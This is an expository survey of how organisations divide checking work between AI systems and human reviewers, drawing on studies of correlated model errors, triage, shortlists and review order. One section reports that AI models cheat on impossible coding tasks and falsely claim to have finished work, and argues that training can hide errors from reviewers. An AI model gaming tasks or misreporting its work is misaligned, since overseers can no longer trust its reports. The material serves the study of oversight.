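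An organisation may be unable to tell from its records whether an AI proposer and an AI reviewer agree because their errors are correlated or because the reviewer copies the proposer. If the two are equally accurate, they disagree with probability 2q(1 − q)(1 − ρ)(1 − η). When q is 0.1, a pair with ρ = 0.8 and no copying disagrees on 3.6% of cases, and so does a pair with independent errors and η = 0.8. The two pairs' public votes also match the truth equally often. Collecting the reviewer's verdict before showing it the proposal would distinguish the pairs, because disagreement would stay at 3.6% for the first and rise to 18% for the second.

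Shared errors also change where people are most useful. Wang assumes that human reviewers have a 20% error rate, AI reviewers have a 10% error rate, and a human judgment costs four times as much as an AI judgment. Wang then looks for the most accurate arrangement within a fixed budget. At a copying rate of 0.5 and with no shared errors, the best choice is an AI proposer with six blind AI reviewers, whose majority is wrong in about 0.3% of cases. If the AI reviewers share every error, the seven together are no better than one, and the best choice is a human proposer, one AI reviewer and a second person who settles disagreements. That arrangement is wrong in 7.2% of cases, compared with 10% for the AI alone, even though both people are less accurate than the AI.

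The benefit of adding a person depends on giving them the right cases. If a person's decisions replace the panel's on randomly chosen unanimous cases, the error rate on those cases becomes the person's own. Three AI reviewers with q = 0.15 and ρ = 0.4 are wrong on about 8% of the cases where they all agree, so replacing their decisions with those of a person who has a 20% error rate would make the results worse. A person helps more on disputed cases, but copying reduces the number of visible disputes.

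Wang's assumptions favour these human arbiters. The people in the model never copy the AI, and their errors are uncorrelated with its errors, whereas the studies described earlier found positive correlations. The model also omits the main benefit that exposure could bring, which is that something the first reviewer noticed could prompt the second to look at the case again. An exposed AI reviewer in the model only copies the earlier verdict or ignores it. The results follow from the assumed probabilities, so they show the effects of given levels of copying and shared error, but not how common either is. Wang says field measurements would need to establish how often people copy AI advice and whether recording a private verdict first changes what they do next.

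Measuring these quantities also costs money. In a second exercise, simulated organisations repeatedly bought pairs of verdicts, one from before exposure and one from after, and used them to choose an arrangement. When copying was common, their error rate was 1.77%, compared with 3.52% for a fixed blind panel of one proposer and three reviewers. Organisations that bought the same data but assumed no copying chose poor arrangements and had an error rate of 9.82%. In five of the six settings, however, the measurements cost more than the extra accuracy was worth. The exception was a setting where people were more accurate than the AI. All the prices are invented, and a real organisation, unlike the simulated ones, could stop measuring once it had learned enough.

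### How similar language models' mistakes are

An organisation might hope to reduce ρ by using models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. When both models in a pair got a question on Helm wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, the average was 42%, against 13%.

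Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did so, even after the researchers had allowed for company and, where they knew it, architecture. Buying from a second supplier therefore gives some protection, but less than one might expect from the number of suppliers. Errors in the answer keys could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement, because accurate models would agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

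This measure differs from the ρ of the panel model because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together. In a review with only two verdicts, two wrong reviewers always agree, so the measure would be 100% for any pair. It is more informative when reviewers must say what is wrong with a case, because several models that name the same imaginary fault can look like independent confirmation.

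Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, in which each firm uses a language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. When 20 firms chose models at random, about 20% of applicants received no interview. If firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, and models should agree in rejecting them, so the gap overstates the harm from shared errors. Still, the result shows that being ranked by a different model gives a rejected applicant few second chances.

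Shared mistakes matter even more when one model checks another's work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge whether free-text answers from other models were correct, without an answer key. They compared the verdicts with a measure of similarity, CAPA, which they calculated from multiple-choice versions of the same questions:

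CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two different wrong answers count as disagreement. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. A CAPA of 0 therefore means that the models agree no more than expected from their accuracy alone.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% versus 41%). Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others.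 The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't establish whether that trend has continued, but Shi and colleagues' 2026 data still show considerable overlap. If the correlation of 0.60 between their two models came entirely from shared draws, a panel of AI reviewers with 15% error rates would err on at least 9% of cases, however many reviewers it had.

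### Mistakes that survive training

The calculations so far treat a reviewer's miss rate as fixed. But when people review an AI's output, training the AI can raise that rate even if the reviewers don't change. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI systems that do safety research. It focuses on tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a model's honesty. Training on human approval discourages only the mistakes that the judges notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

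Suppose a model's early work contains 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 80. Training then removes 72 of the noticeable mistakes and none of the other 20. Reviewers notice eight of the 28 that remain, so their catch rate has fallen from 80% to 29%. The work is better overall, because it contains fewer mistakes and the number that escape review is still 20. But a manager who still assumed an 80% catch rate would conclude from the eight discoveries that only two mistakes remained. Bowkis and colleagues think the result could be worse, because continued training might make mistakes progressively harder to spot.

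They give other reasons why people may miss an AI's mistakes. Some mistakes may not resemble human ones. For instance, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. AI systems can also produce more work than people have time to check carefully.

AI reviewers would not necessarily fill the gap, because systems that share training data, or were trained against the same model of human approval, can have the same blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is safe. If all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, they provide far less assurance than ten independent results, even if each paper is otherwise sound. Checking the papers in pairs may not reveal the problem, because a group can be dependent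 even when no two of its members are correlated.

The argument is weaker for work that has a decisive test, because a program that fails to run gives developers a training signal that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It is also a prediction that no direct measurement yet supports. The researchers cite current models that cheat on impossible coding tasks or falsely claim to have finished their work, but acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. To test how well reviewers cope with hidden errors, they propose an experiment in which one team would prompt an AI to hide mistakes in a collection of research papers and another would try to find them with AI assistance.

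## Dividing the cases and the subtasks between AI and people

The chains and panels described so far use several reviewers on every case. An organisation can save effort by dividing the work between the AI and people instead, but most parts of the work then get only one check. Each way of dividing the work leaves some errors that no reviewer can catch.

| Division | How it works | Errors nobody can catch |
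|---|---|---|
| By case | The AI settles some cases and people settle the rest | Mistakes the AI makes on its cases, and mistakes people make on theirs |
| By subtask | The AI and the person check different requirements of the same case | Mistakes within either part, faults outside both parts, and faults that show only when someone compares the parts |
| By shortlist | The AI narrows the options and a person chooses among them | A right answer that the AI left off the list |

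### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

The simplest rule for dividing cases is to let the AI decide when it is confident and send the rest to people. To set the cut-off, an organisation needs to know how well people would do on the same cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a way to work this out. For each case, the paper's AI gives a probability x that the answer is "true". The probabilities are calibrated, so 80% of the cases with x = 0.8 are true. V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x decides correctly.

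An AI that decides alone does best by answering "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, which makes it right with probability max(x, 1 − x). When V(x) is lower than this, showing the estimate to a person and letting them decide produces more errors than automating the case. The AI should therefore decide these cases, and a person should decide the rest.

A person who made good use of the estimate would never fall below max(x, 1 − x), because they could always follow the AI. In practice, people do fall below it. In this study, they did so mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment.

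How much to tell people also depends on the shape of V. Suppose half the cases in a group have x = 0.5 and half have x = 0.9. The organisation can show people the exact figures or tell them only that the average is 0.7. If V is convex (curved upwards), the average of V(0.5) and V(0.9) is at least as high as V(0.7), so showing the exact figures is at least as good. But if confident estimates made people much lazier, V might have a different shape, and vaguer information might then work better.

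### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues estimated V, then tested designs based on it. Their statements came from a database of claims that annotators had written from Wikipedia, and 65% of them were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, supplied the probabilities, and the researchers calibrated these against the database's labels. In July 2024, each of 1,501 American adults judged 30 statements with the AI's estimate on screen. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of a larger prize.

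These participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but they did better on different cases. When the AI's estimate was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone could do no better than chance. When the estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better to follow the AI. The estimated V was also close to convex.

In September 2024, each member of a new group judged 40 statements, eight under each of five designs. The researchers had already used the first stage to predict each design's accuracy.

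| Statements the AI settles | What people see on the others | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates below 0.33 or above 0.69 | The AI's exact estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Estimates up to 0.39 or from 0.68 | Only that 57% of these statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| None | One of three values: 24%, 57% or 81% likely to be true | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| None | The AI's exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
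| None | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best design was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. Nearly all of that gain came from dividing the statements between the AI and people. Showing people the AI's estimates on their share added 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The estimates added little because V is almost flat in the middle of the range, so people do about equally well whether the estimate is 0.4 or 0.6. The estimates helped much more when people had to judge every statement, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, and the simple three-value signal worked as well as exact figures.

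To see what an ideal merging rule could achieve, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that combined the AI's estimate with the probability the participant gave after seeing it. The model reached 75.3% accuracy, only 0.4 points above the best division. On this task, then, collecting a human judgment on every statement would have gained very little over collecting one only where the AI was unsure.

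#### What happens with a stronger AI

In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the best design would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model. They kept V from the 2024 participants and replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of the new model, using a sample of 5,000 statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
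| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still judge about one statement in seven, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points (the rounded figures in the table suggest 0.3), or roughly three more correct answers for every 100 statements they check. Most of the statements they check would lie near the edges of the uncertain range, where people are hardly better than the AI. If a person always had to make the final decision, accuracy would be more than three points lower than with Sol alone.

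These are projections, since no participant worked with Sol. They assume that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, however the AI produced it. This may not hold, because a value of 0.5 could describe statements that are all hard to judge or an even mixture of obviously true and obviously false ones, and a person might do much better on the mixture. The experiment found a small effect of this kind. People without AI help were 1.6 points more accurate than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also somewhat easier for people. Similarly, the statements on which Sol is still uncertain may be unusually hard for people, and then even the projected gain of 0.4 points is too high.

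The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database's answer key and found that 12 had a wrong or ambiguous label. Sol may therefore be considerably more accurate than its measured 86.4%, which would leave people even less to add.

The evidence also comes from a single task. The participants were untrained, spent under a minute on a typical statement and had only information that a web search could supply. A doctor who has spoken to the patient has information that an AI reading the scan lacks, so V could be much higher on the AI's confident cases. The method should transfer better than the numbers, because an organisation can estimate its own V from records of decisions people made while seeing calibrated estimates.

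#### Weighing misses more heavily

Accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which rarely suits a search for rare faults. In the running example, let x be the AI's probability that a case is faulty, and let one miss do as much harm as 40 false alarms. Measured in false alarms, clearing a case without human review then has an expected cost of 40x, and stopping it has an expected cost of 1 − x. If the person's error rates are the same at every value of x, the expected cost of human review is

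0.20 × 40x + 0.05 × (1 − x)

Human review is the best option when x is between about 0.16% (1 in 640) and 10.6%. If the two errors were equally harmful, the range would be 6% to 83%. An AI that is 90% sure a case is sound (x = 10%) would not be confident enough to clear it under either standard.

If the AI only clears or flags each case, it can't save any work at this ratio of costs. One in 608 of the cases it clears is faulty, as are 9.7% of those it flags, and both rates fall within the range for human review. A graded score might identify some cases that are safe enough to clear automatically. Breast screening programmes use such scores for triage.

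### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold divides cases using only the AI's confidence. In *learning to defer*, developers train a system to predict whether the AI or a person is more likely to be right on each case, using past cases for which they know both the correct answer and what people decided. The system can then keep a case on which it is only 60% confident if people usually get such cases wrong, or give a person a case on which it is 90% confident if people almost always get such cases right.

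Standard triage rules rely on people's past accuracy, which may not predict their accuracy once the AI is introduced. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, study an AI that can recommend either of two actions or make no recommendation. They split the value of a recommendation rule into two parts. The first is the result if people followed every recommendation and otherwise decided as they did before the AI arrived. Standard triage rules optimise only this part. The second is the effect of how people actually respond. People may overrule a recommendation, rightly or wrongly, and they may decide differently when the AI makes no recommendation, for example because they have more time for those cases.

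The fact-checking experiment shows how large the second part can be. Records of people working without AI would have predicted 61% accuracy on the statements that GPT-4o rated as probably false and 74% on those it rated as probably true. People who received the three-value signal were 73% and 78% accurate on these two groups of statements.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested different recommendation rules in an online experiment where each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The most successful rule was based on the assumption that advice would change people's decisions only where they were uncertain. People who got this advice did better than people without help and better than the best algorithm alone. The researchers also considered designers who have data only on unassisted decisions. If people are more likely to take advice on cases they tend to get wrong, those designers should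 train the AI on people's mistakes, not just on the relationship between a case's features and its outcome.

### Rating facts at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided cases by confidence on a task closer to AI oversight, checking whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. Their AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a rating. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common rating. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that rating.

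On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of several raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human majority's answer on those sentences and the AI's answer on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. This figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result.

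Dividing the work also limits accuracy, because people can't catch the AI's mistakes on the cases it keeps. The AI made about 125 mistakes on the 1,638 sentences it kept, so even perfect human ratings of the other 280 would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

#### Which help was useful

The researchers then tested nine forms of AI assistance for people rating the uncertain sentences. Assistance is difficult here because the AI is less accurate than the raters on these sentences. Only search results with selected quotations, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy, raising individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's own rating was right, raters with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without it. When the AI was wrong, they did no worse than unassisted raters (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

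Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to around 85% where the AI was right but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also led to over-reliance. Neither search results without quotations nor a "debate" that presented two opposing AI arguments made a measurable difference.

A later group of raters used the quotations, and their majority votes on the uncertain sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. The increase from 89.3% with unassisted ratings may not be due to the quotations alone, because those ratings came from an earlier round and many raters had practised since then.

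A further round showed how much practice could matter. Unassisted individual accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and dividing the work between the AI and unassisted raters now gave 90.3%. The quotations no longer helped, and the fullest version of the assistant, with verdicts and confidence scores, now made people significantly less accurate. An organisation that tested an assistant only on new staff could therefore keep a feature that makes experienced staff less accurate.

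### Dividing a case by requirement

Court review of debt cases divides naturally into subtasks. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the plaintiff a *default judgment*, but only if the paperwork meets certain legal requirements. Attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen of these requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 judgments that the court had granted to companies that buy debts. They found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment and that 10% awarded too much.

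In a controlled study, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, half of the students with an AI assistant and half without. The assistant assessed seven requirements one at a time and backed each recommendation with quotations or tables from the case file. The students decided every requirement themselves, so the study divides the case into subtasks but does not divide the subtasks between the assistant and the students. It does provide the figures needed to consider such a division.

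| Requirement | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
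| Requested amount matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 26%. The largest gains came on the payment date, balance and address, where students had to search many pages for a specific fact, which takes longer than checking a quotation.

The AI would get all seven requirements if the court gave each one to the more accurate reviewer. Students with the AI scored higher than the AI alone on six of them, although the researchers did not show that these small differences were more than chance. The students caught most of the AI's mistakes. They also accepted some mistakes in cases that unassisted students judged correctly, but the gains from following good recommendations were larger than the losses from accepting these mistakes.

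Seeing the AI's verdicts did not help the DeepMind raters overall, but the law students did well with them. One likely reason is that the DeepMind raters received only the cases on which the AI was weakest, while the law students saw its recommendations on every case.

Accuracy alone can be a poor guide to who should check which requirement. On the match between request and complaint, the students' accuracy was almost the same with the assistant as without it (the one-point difference in the table comes mostly from rounding). But the share of real defects they found rose from 61% to 94%, and extra false alarms offset most of this gain in the accuracy figure. On the debtor's address, accuracy rose by seven points, but the share of defects found fell from 68% to 63%. There were fewer than 20 defects of each kind, so both changes in the share found are uncertain.

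Small error rates also add up when a case has many parts. If errors on different requirements were uncorrelated, a student would get all seven requirements right in about 42% of cases without the AI and about 63% with it.

#### Faults between the parts

Suppose that the reviewers in the running example each take half the requirements. Of the 100 faults, 60 fall under the AI's requirements, 30 fall under the person's, and 10 are visible only to someone who compares the two parts. At their usual rates, the AI catches 51 faults and the person catches 24. The process misses 25, including all 10 that need a comparison. If both reviewed everything under the either-flag rule, it would miss at most 15.

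In a debt case, the contract, the address and the balance might each look acceptable, while the whole file suggests that the company has sued someone who only shares the debtor's name. The default judgment study can't show how often this happens, because the researchers' answer key covers only the listed requirements. An organisation that splits cases this way can make comparing the parts a separate task. One example is the rule that the requested amount must match the complaint, but such a rule covers only a conflict that someone anticipated, so a reviewer has to read the whole case to find others.

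### Letting the AI draw up a shortlist

Some reviews require a choice among many options, such as possible diagnoses for a medical record. The AI can cut the list to a few candidates and leave the choice to a person. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models this process. The AI ranks n options and shows the person the top k, and the person picks the one they rank highest. The AI decides alone if k is 1, and the person decides alone if k is n.

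Both rankings contain random mistakes. In the researchers' main model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to e^(−φd), where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ measures the reviewer's accuracy. When the person and the AI are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, they always find the best option more often with a shortlist of two than either would alone.

With three options and φ = 1 for both reviewers, each alone picks the best option 66.5% of the time. If the AI shortlists two options and the person chooses between them, the figure rises to 69.3%. The AI can remove a wrong option that the person would have chosen, and the person can pick the best option when the AI ranked it second. They still miss the best option in 30.7% of cases. In 21.7% of all cases, the person picks the wrong option from a list that includes the best one, and in 9.0% the AI leaves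 the best one off the list.

The person in the model must choose one of the k options, so they cannot recover an option that is missing from the list, however skilled they are. A real process could add "none of these", but that helps only if the person can tell that an option is missing.

If the AI and the person are not equally accurate, it matters which one is better. Suppose one reviewer has φ = 1.3, and so picks the best of three options 74.2% of the time alone, while the other still has φ = 1. Having the person choose from the AI's shortlist of two barely raises this, to 74.3%, if the person is the better reviewer, but lowers it to 71.4% if the AI is, in which case the AI should decide alone. A more accurate AI mainly makes it more likely that the best option is on the list, where it usually is already, while a more accurate person improves the final choice directly. Donahue and colleagues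 found the same asymmetry in simulations with ten options and a different model of mistakes.

All these gains depend on the person ranking the options independently of the AI. The researchers also modelled *anchoring*, in which the AI's ranking pulls the person's towards it. With complete anchoring, the person treats the AI's order as the true one and departs from it only by accident. The shortlist then always does worse than the AI alone, because the person adds random errors and no new information. In the example with three options and φ = 1 for both, accuracy falls from 66.5% to 55.2%. With partial anchoring, a shortlist can still help if the pull is weak or the list is short. Showing the candidates in random order would at least hide which one the AI ranked first.

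## Choosing who judges first

In the shortlist model, a person who simply followed the AI's ranking did worse than the AI alone. The same risk exists wherever a person sees the AI's output, but an organisation can influence that risk by choosing when to show the output. Experiments suggest that people who commit to a verdict before seeing the AI's advice accept wrong advice less often, but also make less use of right advice. The better order therefore depends partly on how good the advice is.

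### What each reviewer knows at each step

| Step | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI analyses the case alone | The person analyses the case alone and records a provisional verdict |
| 2 | The person receives the case and the AI's output together | The AI analyses the case, either alone or with the person's verdict in its input |
| 3 | The person gives their only verdict | The person sees the AI's output and keeps or changes their verdict |
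| What the records contain | The AI's verdict and a human verdict that it may have influenced | The person's unassisted verdict, the AI's verdict and the final verdict |

In AI-first review, the AI's output affects how the person searches for faults. They may find a fault they would have overlooked, or clear a case they would have flagged. In human-first review, the person sees the output after searching, so it helps only if they are willing to reconsider their decision. Le and colleagues, summarising earlier research, link AI-first review with over-reliance and note that experts who judge first tend not to use good advice.

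The running example shows what is at stake. At an error correlation of 0.3, as calculated earlier, the AI flags about 13 of the 20 faults that the person would miss alone and adds 577 false alarms. It also clears about 8 of the 80 faults that the person would catch, and about 280 of the person's 495 false alarms. Let r be the probability that right advice corrects a verdict the person would have got wrong, and w the probability that wrong advice spoils a verdict they would have got right. Then

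faults missed = 20 − 13r + 8w

false alarms = 495 − 280r + 577w

If r and w are both 0.5, the process misses 17.5 faults and raises about 644 false alarms, halfway between the person's results and the AI's. An order that makes people follow right and wrong advice more often by the same amount only moves the process toward the AI's error rates, which is an improvement if the AI is the better reviewer. The process can beat both reviewers only if people follow right advice more often than wrong advice. With r at 0.6 and w at 0.2, it misses about 14 faults and raises about 442 false alarms, fewer of each than either reviewer alone.

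Human-first review records the person's verdict before and after the AI's advice, so an organisation can calculate r and w from its own records once it knows the right answers. It can also use the verdicts given before the advice to estimate the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's. AI-first review produces no unassisted verdict, so the organisation would have to run a comparison group to learn whether the advice helps.

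### Experiments with older AI systems

The first controlled comparisons used systems that gave a score or a label and could not discuss the case. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen had people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, use a statistical risk score to help predict outcomes for loan applicants and for criminal defendants awaiting trial. In one version, participants had to make their own prediction before seeing the score. *Who Goes First?* describes the resulting gain in predictive performance as marginal, and reports that a similar 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton found no difference between the two orders.

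Another of Green and Chen's results suggests why the gain was so small. In every version, participants failed to judge how accurate the score and their own predictions were, and they did not adjust how much they relied on the score to how accurate it was. If people cannot tell good advice from bad, changing who judges first mostly changes how much advice they accept, whether good or bad.

#### Committing before seeing advice

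Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs meant to make people think before accepting advice. Their 199 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

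Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The researchers called three others cognitive forcing functions. In one, participants decided first and could then update their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
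|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, since people without AI still did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong. The designs also did not improve overall accuracy. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, participants were right about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and about 67% under the forcing designs. This loss of about 5 points on three quarters of the meals nearly cancels out the 19-point gain on the quarter that the AI got wrong. These averages are only indirect evidence about deciding first because they pool all three forcing designs, although the designs did not differ significantly from one another.

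#### Veterinary radiologists

*Who Goes First?* provides more direct evidence, because the two groups in its experiment differed only in when the AI's output appeared. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven worked AI-first and eight human-first. The answer key came from earlier readings by 10 to 13 other radiologists. A finding counted as present if at least half of them had reported it.

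When the AI flagged a finding, AI-first radiologists reported it 71% of the time and human-first radiologists 65% of the time. This difference was statistically significant at the researchers' 10% threshold but not at the more common 5% one. A second analysis gave stronger evidence. The screen showed a flag only if the AI's confidence was at least 60%, so a sudden rise in the reporting rate at that point must come largely from the flag. The rise was 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 in the human-first group. Most of the extra agreement was on minor findings. When a flagged finding needed immediate care, AI-first radiologists reported it 67% of the time and human-first radiologists 65% of the time.

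On the findings with the most reliable answer key, the effect depended on whether the AI was right.

| | AI-first accuracy | Human-first accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

On these figures, AI-first review is two percentage points more accurate than human-first review when the AI is right and four points less accurate when it is wrong, so it is more accurate overall if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings. Even so, the AI-first group was only one point more accurate overall (91% against 90%), and the study was too small to establish a difference of that size.

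The human-first radiologists hardly used the AI's advice. They changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional decisions, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They rated the AI as useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Judging first did not measurably slow them down. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image, but the human-first radiologists often spent very little of that time on the AI's output. A clinic gains little from buying an accurate AI if its radiologists rarely reconsider their decisions after seeing the output.

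### A randomised trial with 70 clinicians

At the second step, language models can do more than display a label: they can compare two sets of reasoning, explain where they differ and answer questions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with such a system, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with custom instructions. The 70 participants were American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and 39 were still in specialist training.

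Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each one, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two physicians scored each answer out of 19 points without knowing which group it came from. The percentages below are therefore average scores, not the share of patients correctly diagnosed.

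#### The two workflows and the synthesis

The 27 physicians in the AI-first group began by pasting the case into the system. It listed five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, and seven next steps. The physicians could use this output while they wrote their own answers.

The 43 participants in the human-first group started with conventional resources such as Google, the medical database PubMed and the clinical reference UpToDate. They wrote a full set of answers, then pasted these into the AI system along with the case. After reading its response, they had to revise or keep their answers.

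In both groups, the system could then produce a *synthesis* of the two analyses, a table showing whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed each candidate diagnosis, with short comments on the evidence for and against. The system also pointed out agreements and disagreements and prompted the physician to discuss the case. The human-first group was meant to see the synthesis straight after the AI's recommendations, but it was optional for the AI-first group, so the groups differed in more than order.

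#### Diagnostic performance

| | Average mark | Gain over conventional resources (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | – |
| Human-first | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI-first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |

Both orders clearly beat conventional resources, but the trial found no reliable difference between the two. After adjustment for the cases and the physicians, AI-first review led by 3.0 points (p = 0.22). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of human-first review to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller gap that would matter in practice.

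AI-first physicians did score 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would most directly affect a patient's care (p = 0.026). However, these parts make up only 4 of the 19 points available, and this was one of several secondary comparisons. The test also treated cases as independent, although the average physician completed about four, so the result is probably less certain than the p-value implies.

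The 75% baseline comes from the human-first group's first answers, before they saw the AI's output. Some of their improvement may have come from just looking at the case again, and the trial had no comparison group that took a second look without AI.

Neither order achieved complementarity. The AI's own answers averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%. This was higher than either group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

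#### Willingness to revise

Unlike the veterinary radiologists, the human-first physicians often changed their minds. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). Even the 14 who never discussed a case with the system changed some of their answers after reading its output. The written format may have helped, because a physician can add a next step without admitting that the original answer was wrong, which is harder with a yes-or-no verdict. The requirement to revise or keep each answer and the AI's comments on their reasoning may also have helped.

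An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues suggests that the structure of the workflow matters, perhaps more than the order. It used the same cases and marking scheme but gave physicians an ordinary version of the AI, and their performance did not improve significantly. Everett and colleagues attribute the better result in their own trial to the customised system. However, 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one, so experience could explain part of the improvement. The separate effect of the synthesis is also unknown, because both groups in the new trial had access to it.

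AI-first review took an average of 631 seconds per case and human-first review took 688, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six human-first physicians who had not followed the instructions in every case. Some of those six had pasted in the case without their own answers.

The trial has other limits. The written cases already contained the history, examination and test results, which a doctor normally has to gather. The volunteers were probably more favourable to AI than most physicians. They took part between December 2024 and January 2025, and the GPT-4 system they used is now old. Everett and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

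### The human's verdict can bias the AI

Human-first review keeps the AI from influencing the person's first judgment, but the person's judgment can then influence the AI. In the trial, the human-first physicians submitted the case and their own answers together. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but while reading the transcripts, the researchers suspected that it was not doing so.

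After the trial, they checked this in a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group, drawn from two of the six patient descriptions. In each case, they looked for three diagnoses that a human-first physician had written before using the AI, and counted how often all three appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list.

| | AI had received the physician's answers | AI had received only the case |
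|---|---|---|
| AI's list contained all three diagnoses | 48% | 3% |
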